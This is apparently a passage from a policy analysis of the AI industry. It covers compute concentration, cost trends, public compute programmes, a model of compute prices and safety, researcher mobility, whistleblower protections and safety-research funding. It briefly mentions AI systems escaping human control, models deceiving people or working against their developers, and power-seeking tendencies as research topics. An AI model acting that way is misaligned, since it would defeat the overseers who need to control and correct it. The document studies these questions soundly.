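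Google supplies Anthropic with computing power, invests in it and acts as a guarantor for its data centres, but also competes with it through Google DeepMind. Google profits when Anthropic succeeds, so it has a reason not to treat Anthropic badly. But if chips became very scarce, Google would have to choose between supplying Anthropic and supplying Google DeepMind.

Anthropic reduces this dependence by using several suppliers. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Some of its compute now comes from a second direct rival, but relying on two such suppliers is safer for Anthropic than relying on one.

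### Why older capabilities spread

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls as chips and training methods improve, so a group with a small budget can match today's frontier in time and still fall further behind the leaders. Suppose the cost falls threefold a year. A group with a tenth of today's frontier budget can afford today's frontier capability after ln 10 / ln 3 years, or about 2.1 years. If the cost of a frontier run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the leaders will by then be spending 6.3 times as much as they do now, and the group's unchanged budget will have fallen from a tenth to a sixty-third of theirs.

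The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Chips alone have become about 1.3 times as cost-effective each year, which sets a lower limit on the rate. Better methods raise it further, by an amount that is harder to measure. The table shows how long a group with a tenth of the leaders' budget needs to reach today's frontier level. In the last column, the group's budget also grows 2.4-fold a year, so it stays at a tenth of the leaders'.

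| Yearly fall in cost | Fixed budget | Budget that grows with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (better chips only) | 8.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

Chinese developers provide a rough test of these rates. In the year to mid-2025, Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research and development, about 1/23 of what OpenAI spent in 2024. If each year costs fell threefold and both budgets grew 2.4-fold, a company in Z.ai's position would be about 19 months behind. The Chinese lag has averaged seven months, and the longest was fourteen. Even a fourteen-month lag would require costs to fall about sixfold a year.

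This comparison is loose because the lag is for the best Chinese model at each time, which often wasn't Z.ai's, but it suggests that costs fall faster for followers than the threefold assumption implies. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments and use distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models for distillation. MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's spending does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

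The number of very large models is likely to grow even if the frontier stays concentrated. The first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Limiting the number of frontier developers would therefore delay, but not prevent, the spread of a dangerous capability.

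### The gap between companies and universities

Universities could once build models as large as any company's. Researchers have called the loss of this parity the "compute divide" since at least 2020, when Ahmed and Wahed used the term in *The De-democratization of AI*. Academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023, according to figures from Besiroglu and colleagues cited by Pilz and colleagues. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap largely to money. They also note that individuals or small teams do much doctoral research, which suits smaller projects.

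The gap appears to be widening. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers more than 50 American institutions, puts annual growth in computing capacity at about 18 per cent for universities, 43 per cent for national laboratories and 78 per cent for industry. At those rates, university capacity would be 2.3 times as large after five years, and industry capacity 18 times as large.

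University researchers can rent chips, but only in modest numbers. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, renting 1,000 chips for 30 days costs between $1.1 million and $2.2 million, which a large research grant could cover. Renting as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025 would cost at least $216 million for the same period.

*Resource Democratization*, a survey of American AI researchers by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, contradicted the popular view that compute is the main obstacle to AI research. However, people choose projects that suit their resources, so a researcher who has given up on training large models may not report a shortage of compute.

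Access to computing power matters for safety mainly because it limits the research that universities and other outside groups can do. A few chips are still enough to examine the inner workings of a small open-weight model. Researchers can test a company's released model by sending it questions, and work on theory or policy needs almost no compute. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, also takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, much of this work can involve fairly recent capabilities.

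Outside groups cannot afford to test new ways of training a frontier model. If researchers compare three safer training methods with the usual one, and run each three times to check that the results are not due to chance, they need twelve training runs. At GPT-4's training cost, these would cost $480 million. At a hundredth of that scale they would cost $4.8 million, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Researchers can look for a trend across several small models, but the trend may not hold once a model gains new abilities.

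For some important work, such as testing an unreleased model or examining an accident inside a company, outside researchers need the developer's permission, and having their own compute doesn't help. However, if AI systems start doing much of the safety research, even groups that now need few chips could need many.

### Public compute programmes

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by building machines for researchers or paying for time on existing ones. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers submit short proposals to use computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute. An official task force had recommended $2.6 billion for the full programme over six years, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a month. American researchers can also compete for time on the Department of Energy's supercomputers,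 such as Frontier, which has about 38,000 AI chips and serves many sciences besides AI.

Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Academics and small companies apply for time on it, and the government's AI Security Institute has priority access to the national programme that includes Isambard-AI. The European Union co-funds JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. European and German programmes share its computing time. In 2025 the EU also announced plans for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

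Isambard-AI has about 3 per cent as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, and JUPITER has about 12 per cent. Both are large enough for substantial safety experiments if one project can use most of the machine for several weeks. Dividing the time among hundreds of projects supports more researchers but rules out the largest experiments. A programme meant to check frontier developers' claims would probably have to reserve long periods for a few teams.

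### What the price of compute does to safety

A government could also change how developers behave by making compute more or less expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the consequences for safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses *X*ₚ units for performance and *X*ₛ for safety, the results are

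*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

Here *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how much extra compute helps. The most important quantity is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

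A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the disaster harms everyone.

When the price of compute rises, developers buy less of it for both performance and safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster halves its spending on each. Its performance falls by 29 per cent. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 93 per cent, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 88 per cent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of a weaker system. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

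Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates, which would make cheap compute safer. But that research concerned everyday chatbot behaviour. Preventing a highly capable system from escaping human control could become much harder as its abilities grow, in which case expensive compute would be safer.

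Subsidising compute for one developer can reduce safety if the discount is small, because the race continues with more resources. If the discount is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. In the model, the chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100 per cent. This result assumes that the developer values performance only as a way to win. A company that also wanted powerful AI as soon as possible might use the cheaper compute to go faster.

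In the model, governments often should not subsidise the more careful developer. If that developer differs from its rival only in expecting a disaster to be worse, subsidising it can make the rival cut more corners to stay competitive. Subsidising the less careful developer can be better, because it is then under less pressure and its careful rival will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up. Subsidising the careful developer is reliably better only when the rival believes that safety is trivially easy and the winner alone can cause a disaster.

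A government could instead pay only for compute used in safety research, but developers can use the same chips to improve performance. A developer that already uses 20 units for safety and receives 10 more for that purpose could move 10 of its original units to performance and still show that it had used the grant as intended. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer gets cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. Such contracts would work only if someone could measure the level of safety achieved.

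Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on many calculated examples but did not prove them mathematically. Their model also fixes the number of developers, so it leaves out any effect of compute prices on how many enter the market. In the earlier break-even example, the market could support four developers instead of five if yearly costs rose from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. Higher prices would probably also slow progress, because developers would buy less compute. The model cannot capture this, since it has only one round and no measure of time. In the race models, the effect of extra resources on risk could change with the number of competitors.

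Higher rental prices for AI chips would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which designs its own chips and earns money by renting them out. A tax on all large-scale use of AI chips would affect developers more evenly, as long as other governments imposed one too.

### Few owners and the case for regulation

Unlike ideas or copied software, advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count and sellers can withhold. Five American companies own 71 per cent of AI compute, so a regulator could learn a lot from a few inspections. Pilz and colleagues, drawing on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. CNAS recommends attaching basic safety and security conditions to government approvals for AI infrastructure.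 The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

Oversight of this kind works best for the largest training runs. A rule that applied to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have covered one known model in early 2025 but could cover over 200 by 2030. Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but better methods could let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about a ninth as many in two years.

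Developers may also spread one training run across several data centres, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done. This makes it harder to judge a run from a single site, though a regulator could still ask the developer's suppliers for their combined records. Controls on large training runs do not stop people from running copies of a model once someone has published it or stolen its parameters.

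The objection to relying on compute owners is that they would gain power over everyone who depends on them. A cloud company that had to check its customers' training plans could learn about a rival's next model. If it could refuse service on safety grounds, it might be quicker to judge a competitor unsafe. Regulators also do not always benefit from having few companies to oversee, because a provider could become too big to fail.

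However, oversight does not require so few owners. Inspecting twenty companies would take more work than inspecting five but would still be practical, and a developer refused by one could ask nineteen others. Reducing the number to one or two would make inspection only slightly easier while giving the remaining owners far more control. The stronger case is therefore for monitoring the existing large owners without encouraging them to merge.

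The rules could also let the owners of compute know who is using it without giving them the power to refuse it. Owners could report their largest customers to a public body, and only that body would decide whether a training run must stop. Owners could also be required to offer rival developers the same terms they give their own. This would limit the cloud companies' power over developers, but it would make the public body's independence and technical skill much more important.

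## Movement of researchers between companies and universities

A public body that oversees frontier developers needs staff who know how to train frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Companies keep much of this knowledge secret, so it spreads partly when people change jobs. Researchers move from universities to companies, move between companies, and leave established companies to found new ones or to work for governments and independent evaluators. These moves change how many organisations can build advanced AI and how many people outside those organisations can judge whether it is safe.

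### From universities to companies

In 2004, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry. By 2020 almost 70 per cent did, according to a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson that MIT Sloan summarised. Companies had also increased their hiring of AI professors eightfold since 2006.

The trend has since partly reversed. The table shows where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went, based on survey data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The totals include a few who took government jobs.

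| Year | Industry | Academia | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 123 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

The number of graduates entering industry was roughly flat after 2022, but industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. Stanford HAI's summary mistakenly describes the share as flat. Of the 80 additional graduates in 2024, 66 went into academia. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. However, some of the new academic jobs are probably temporary research posts, and the people in them may still leave for companies a few years later.

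The figures also cover only people's first jobs. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by linking their publications to Census Bureau employment records. Industry employed 48 per cent of them in 2001 and 68 per cent in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Over ten years, 20 per cent of academics would leave at the lower rate and 29 per cent at the higher rate. About 70 per cent of those who left stayed in industry for the next five years.

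After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who moved each year to large, established companies (those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history) rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while moves to other companies did not increase. OpenAI was too young and too small to count as one of these companies, and the data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The study therefore shows talent becoming more concentrated in big companies, but does not show how much of that talent today's frontier developers have hired.

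Higher pay and better access to compute are obvious reasons for researchers to leave universities for companies. In 2021 the top 1 per cent of AI researchers earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By June 2025 some companies were offering new PhDs high six-figure or even seven-figure salaries (Sternlicht, 2025, *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*).

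### What universities lose

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to study which academics move to industry and what happens to their influence. Academics were more likely to move if they were junior, highly cited or working in deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Their citations rose at first after the move, but this gain shrank the longer they stayed. A 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, also found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave, and that their later research tended to be less novel and less influential.

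Academics who move to industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics who moved between universities, so that everyone in the comparison had chosen to change jobs. Three years after the move, the industry group's output of papers had fallen by nearly two-thirds relative to the university group's, while its output of patents was about six times as high.

Researchers who leave universities for companies may learn just as much even if they publish less. Someone studying deception in AI models, for example, may do better work at a company, which can give them access to unreleased systems. But the company decides whether anyone else can read the results, and it may prefer not to publish unfavourable findings about its own product. These moves can therefore improve safety research inside companies while leaving outsiders less able to check it.

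Students also lose when AI professors leave universities. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied what happened to AI start-ups founded by graduates of universities that had lost AI professors. In a 2022 draft, they counted 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, with 149 professors taking industry jobs and 62 founding start-ups.

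One study compared universities by their losses of tenured AI professors four to six years before a given class graduated. An increase of one standard deviation in these losses was associated with nearly 5 per cent fewer AI founders in that class, and the founders raised about 20 per cent less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. The most likely explanation is that students already enrolled when a professor left had some chance to learn from them, while students who arrived later had none.

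Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations. A general decline of the affected universities is unlikely, because they still attracted talented PhD students and their graduates founded as many technology companies outside AI as before. Gofman and Jin didn't measure safety research, but if their own explanation is right, a university that loses its few experts on AI safety may train fewer new ones for years, and regulators and evaluators would have fewer people to recruit.

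### Hiring between developers

Google lost two of its best-known AI researchers in one week of June 2026, according to Southern's (2026) *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. Google had rehired him from his start-up, Character.AI, less than two years earlier, in a deal that reportedly cost it $2.7 billion. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that he had most recently worked on AI coding tools, an area where Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

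In May, Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training Claude. A year earlier, Meta had led the bidding for researchers. It recruited several from OpenAI for its new Superintelligence Labs, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

These sums make sense if a recruit saves the company months of work. A published paper usually describes the method that succeeded. Someone who worked on the project also knows which methods failed, what went wrong in the training run and which results to distrust. Their old employer keeps this knowledge too, so its models don't get worse, but its lead shrinks.

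A secret is harder to keep when more employees know it. If 50 people know a valuable method and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of joining a rival in a given year, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With ten people, the chance is 18 per cent. A developer could therefore protect its lead by telling fewer employees, but its own safety staff might then not know how the model works.

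Meta's experience fits the idea that hiring researchers helps a company catch up with its competitors. After a disappointing release in 2025, its Muse Spark model scored within a point of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2026. But Meta also had about a million H100-equivalents of compute, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff.

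California law makes it easy for researchers to change employers, and most leading American AI developers have their headquarters there. The state's courts have long refused to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025, so the rules still vary by state. British courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used agreements of up to a year in Britain. Even in California, trade-secret law forbids researchers to take confidential files to a new employer, though they will still remember what they learned.

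Leading AI developers are only weeks or months apart, so if a non-compete made a researcher wait a year before joining a rival, most of what they knew about their old employer's methods would be out of date when they started. Wider use of non-competes could therefore lengthen leads and give a careful leader more time for safety work. It would also trap people in companies they considered reckless. Agreements that restricted only moves to rival developers would avoid part of this problem, because people could still leave for regulators, universities or evaluators.

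Recruits also take safety methods with them. Chris Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which made this research one of its specialities. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as a safety technique. It trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method spread across the industry, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A recruit who brings such a method to a rival can therefore make its models both safer and more competitive.

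When researchers change jobs, safety practices probably spread less reliably than technical know-how. A new employer can use a faster training method immediately and has a strong incentive to do so. A researcher whose old company let the safety team delay a release can describe that rule to the new employer but has no power to introduce it.

People who care about safety may also gather at the same company. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he joined Anthropic the same month. Moves like his make the more careful company more careful and the other less so. If only the winning company's precautions matter, such moves improve safety when the more careful company wins. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, so they make a catastrophe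 more likely.

### Companies founded by departing staff

All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, have left Google. Seven founded companies and one joined OpenAI, according to The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. Shazeer, one of the seven founders, later returned to Google and now works at OpenAI. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, has also left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

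Concern about safety has also led people to start new AI developers. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, including how seriously it took safety, and started their company in 2021. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it planned to build nothing else until it had safe superintelligent AI.

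Anthropic is the best test of whether such departures help. Its supporters argue that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do research on the most capable models, show that precautions are commercially viable and press rivals to adopt them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic influenced the other two, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its November 2023 AI summit, so they might have done so anyway.

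Critics reply that Anthropic's founding added another competitor. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly because it feared speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, reportedly in part because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's existence sped up OpenAI's release even though Anthropic had held back its own chatbot. In early 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index, though Google was close behind and would probably have ended that lead soon anyway.

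*Racing to the precipice* gives a rough estimate of how much a new company would have to reduce enmity to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. When teams know each other's capabilities, *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 per cent. To bring it back to 42 per cent, the new company would have to reduce enmity among all three teams to about 0.35. A company founded because of a quarrel might well increase enmity instead, and with three teams at 0.6 the chance of disaster is 59 per cent.

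The model leaves out the newcomer's research and its example to others, the main benefits Anthropic's supporters claim. It also treats the third team as an addition, although Anthropic's founders would otherwise have kept strengthening OpenAI or another developer. Their departure gave OpenAI a rival but also took away some of its best people. The benefit was probably greatest while rivals were copying Anthropic's policies, and has become harder to see since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, the added competition has increased as the company has grown.

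Departing staff can avoid this trade-off by joining organisations that don't build frontier models. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, in 2024. Former staff know what a developer could be hiding and which tests it could easily pass. They may also keep shares in their old employer or hope to return to the industry, so organisations that evaluate models need rules about both. Their expertise doesn't help if the developer won't let them test the model.

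### What employees can do

A developer that depends on a few hundred specialists can't easily ignore them. Some industry analysts consider experienced frontier researchers even scarcer than compute, according to Gulf News' *The AI talent war just escalated*. Researchers can refuse a task, resign or speak publicly, and a group that acts together is much harder to replace than one person.

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, which suggests that staff have to keep up the pressure for a concession to last.

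Employees do not always use their influence for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The board had the formal power to restrain the company but could not use it without losing nearly all the staff. Many of those employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that Altman's dismissal had put at risk.

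Researchers have more bargaining power when there are several AI developers. A researcher who objects to a release can then find another well-paid job within days, and the company knows this. If there were only one developer, leaving would mean giving up frontier work. Concentration therefore weakens the threat to resign, although a resignation would no longer strengthen a competitor.

Equity makes leaving a company expensive even when other jobs are plentiful. Technology companies typically release an employee's shares over four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. A researcher with a $4 million grant who resigned after 18 months would give up $2.5 million. A rival company may replace the lost shares with its own, but a university or government agency can't.

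Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its cooperation. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from them. Mint reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible stock-market listings in mid-2026. A listing would eventually let staff sell freely, but it would also tie their savings to a share price that a public warning could lower.

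### Warnings and whistleblowers

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They mainly objected that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous things an AI developer might do are legal.

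California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

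The Californian protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem in another team may not qualify. It covers reports to officials and to people with authority inside the company, but not to journalists. Someone who wants to warn the public still has to respect confidentiality. They may be able to say that a model is dangerous but not explain why, so readers have to decide whether to trust them without seeing the evidence.

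Reports to officials help only if the officials understand them. A regulator that receives a technical warning about a training run needs someone who can tell a serious flaw from an ordinary bug, and it competes for that person with companies that pay several times as much.

### How few people work on safety

Few people are qualified to give or assess such warnings. Stephen McAleese, who has repeatedly counted the people in the field, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research. His count mostly covers dedicated safety organisations and teams, so it misses people who do safety work as part of another job. For comparison, Akcigit and colleagues put the number of AI researchers in American industry alone at roughly 18,000 for the years 2011 to 2021.

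Developers rarely publish how many of their staff work on safety, so the share of safety researchers they employ is uncertain. If the three leading American companies employed a third of the 600 technical safety researchers, they would control what 200 people could study and publish. Many of the other researchers also rely on these companies for access to models or for their next job.

A change at one company can therefore affect a noticeable part of the field. OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling very advanced AI in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. That August, Kokotajlo said the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. A drop of 14 would be more than 2 per cent of the technical safety researchers McAleese later counted worldwide. Some who left, including Leike, continued their work at Anthropic, which kept their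 skills in the field but left them dependent on another frontier developer.

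## Who pays for safety research, and where it is done

Universities and non-profits could hire more of the researchers who leave developers' safety teams if they had the money. Frontier developers have much more money, but weak incentives to spend it on findings that would help their rivals just as much.

### Why developers spend too little

Once a researcher publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Economists call something with these properties a public good. Companies tend to spend too little on public goods because they bear the full cost of what they fund but get only part of the benefit.

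Suppose developers together spend *G* million dollars on shared safety research, and the total benefit to them is 20√*G* million. The first $25 million then brings $100 million in benefits, but the next $100 million in benefits takes another $75 million. If *n* equal developers share the benefit equally, a developer that spends one more dollar gets back 10/(*n*√*G*) dollars. Developers stop adding money when this falls to one dollar, which happens when √*G* = 10/*n*. Total spending therefore settles at

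*G* = 100/*n*²

| Developers | Total spending ($m) | Total benefit ($m) | Benefit minus spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 36 |

Five developers would do much better if they agreed to spend $20 million each on safety research. But if four of them kept the agreement, the fifth would gain about $16 million by spending nothing.

If developers benefit in proportion to their size, the largest developer's share affects total spending on safety research more than the number of developers does. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the largest developer wants total spending of $16 million (100 × 0.4²) and the second-largest wants only $9 million, so the largest pays for all of it.

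If a donor tries to fill the gap, developers may cut their own spending. If a donor gives $15 million in the two-developer case, the developers need to add only $10 million to reach the same $25 million as before. To increase the total, the donor has to give more than $25 million or pay for research that the developers would never have done.

Even a single developer would spend too little on safety research, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the public gained nine times as much from the research as developers did, the best level of spending would be $10 billion. Merging five developers into one would raise spending 25-fold, but only to $100 million, which is 1 per cent of the best level.

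Some safety research pays for itself. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe three commercial reasons to do it: a good reputation attracts staff and customers, some research helps a company comply with regulations, and some makes its models more useful. Competition for customers could increase spending on such research. But a developer gains most from such a finding by keeping it secret, which stops other developers from using it to make their models safer.

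### Where the money comes from

The leading developers do not publish budgets for their safety research. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies were investing substantial resources in model safety, but he gave no figure. Any figure would depend on how safety research is defined. Training a chatbot on human feedback, for example, could count as safety research or as product development.

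Grants to outside researchers are easier to count. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In the table, Coefficient Giving's totals come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and most of the other funders' totals come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which compiles public information about funders.

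| Funder | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168m | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mainly training and recruiting people) |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351m | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1bn expected | The same |
| OpenAI Foundation | June 2026 | Over $130m | Grants it was still finalising for model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
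| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $60m | AI safety money it directed, much of it from other donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $63m | Grants recommended in its main round, most of them on extreme risks from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10m | AI safety research, mostly academic |
| UK Alignment Project | First round | £27m | About 60 research projects, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies |
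| AI Forge (United States) | 2026 | About $1.5m | One award for a year of university research |

Totals can differ considerably depending on how grants are counted. Manifund added up all the published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds and got $409 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of subjects. The published list also leaves out Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend).

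Manifund's estimates for the funders in its main table add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because some funders give money to others on the list, so that money is counted twice. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $1.85 billion on compute and infrastructure in about 17 days.

Governments provide far less funding than philanthropies. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the £27 million Alignment Project, to which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. When ministers announced the first grants in February 2026, they promised a second round that summer. Later that year, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic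 grants. In the United States, two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge with help from CAISI. AI Forge pays universities to study how to understand, control and test AI systems.

Companies also give computing power. In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year, more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project, although the cost to Nvidia may be well below the stated value.

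### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large count of publications and runs to March 2025. It compares papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those from six leading American universities. The companies published 383 papers on safety and reliability, which was 18 per cent of their generative AI papers, and the universities published 795, which was 13 per cent of theirs.

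Other researchers cite company papers far more than university papers. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted about 78 citations per company paper on generative AI and 22 per university paper. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. These counts suggest that a few companies strongly influence which problems the rest of the field works on, although citations measure attention rather than quality, and a company with a famous model attracts attention easily.

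The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. By the end of the period, only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. Just 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, false statements by models, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some.

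Delaney and colleagues reviewed the 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published on safe AI development between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
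| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through mathematical proof | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
| Deliberately building small models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

The first four subjects account for 86 per cent of the papers. Companies may study the others without publishing, so Delaney and colleagues also considered each subject's commercial benefits. They identified three subjects that have few or no papers and that companies are unlikely to gain stronger incentives to study: safety by design, deliberately misbehaving models, and interactions between AI systems.

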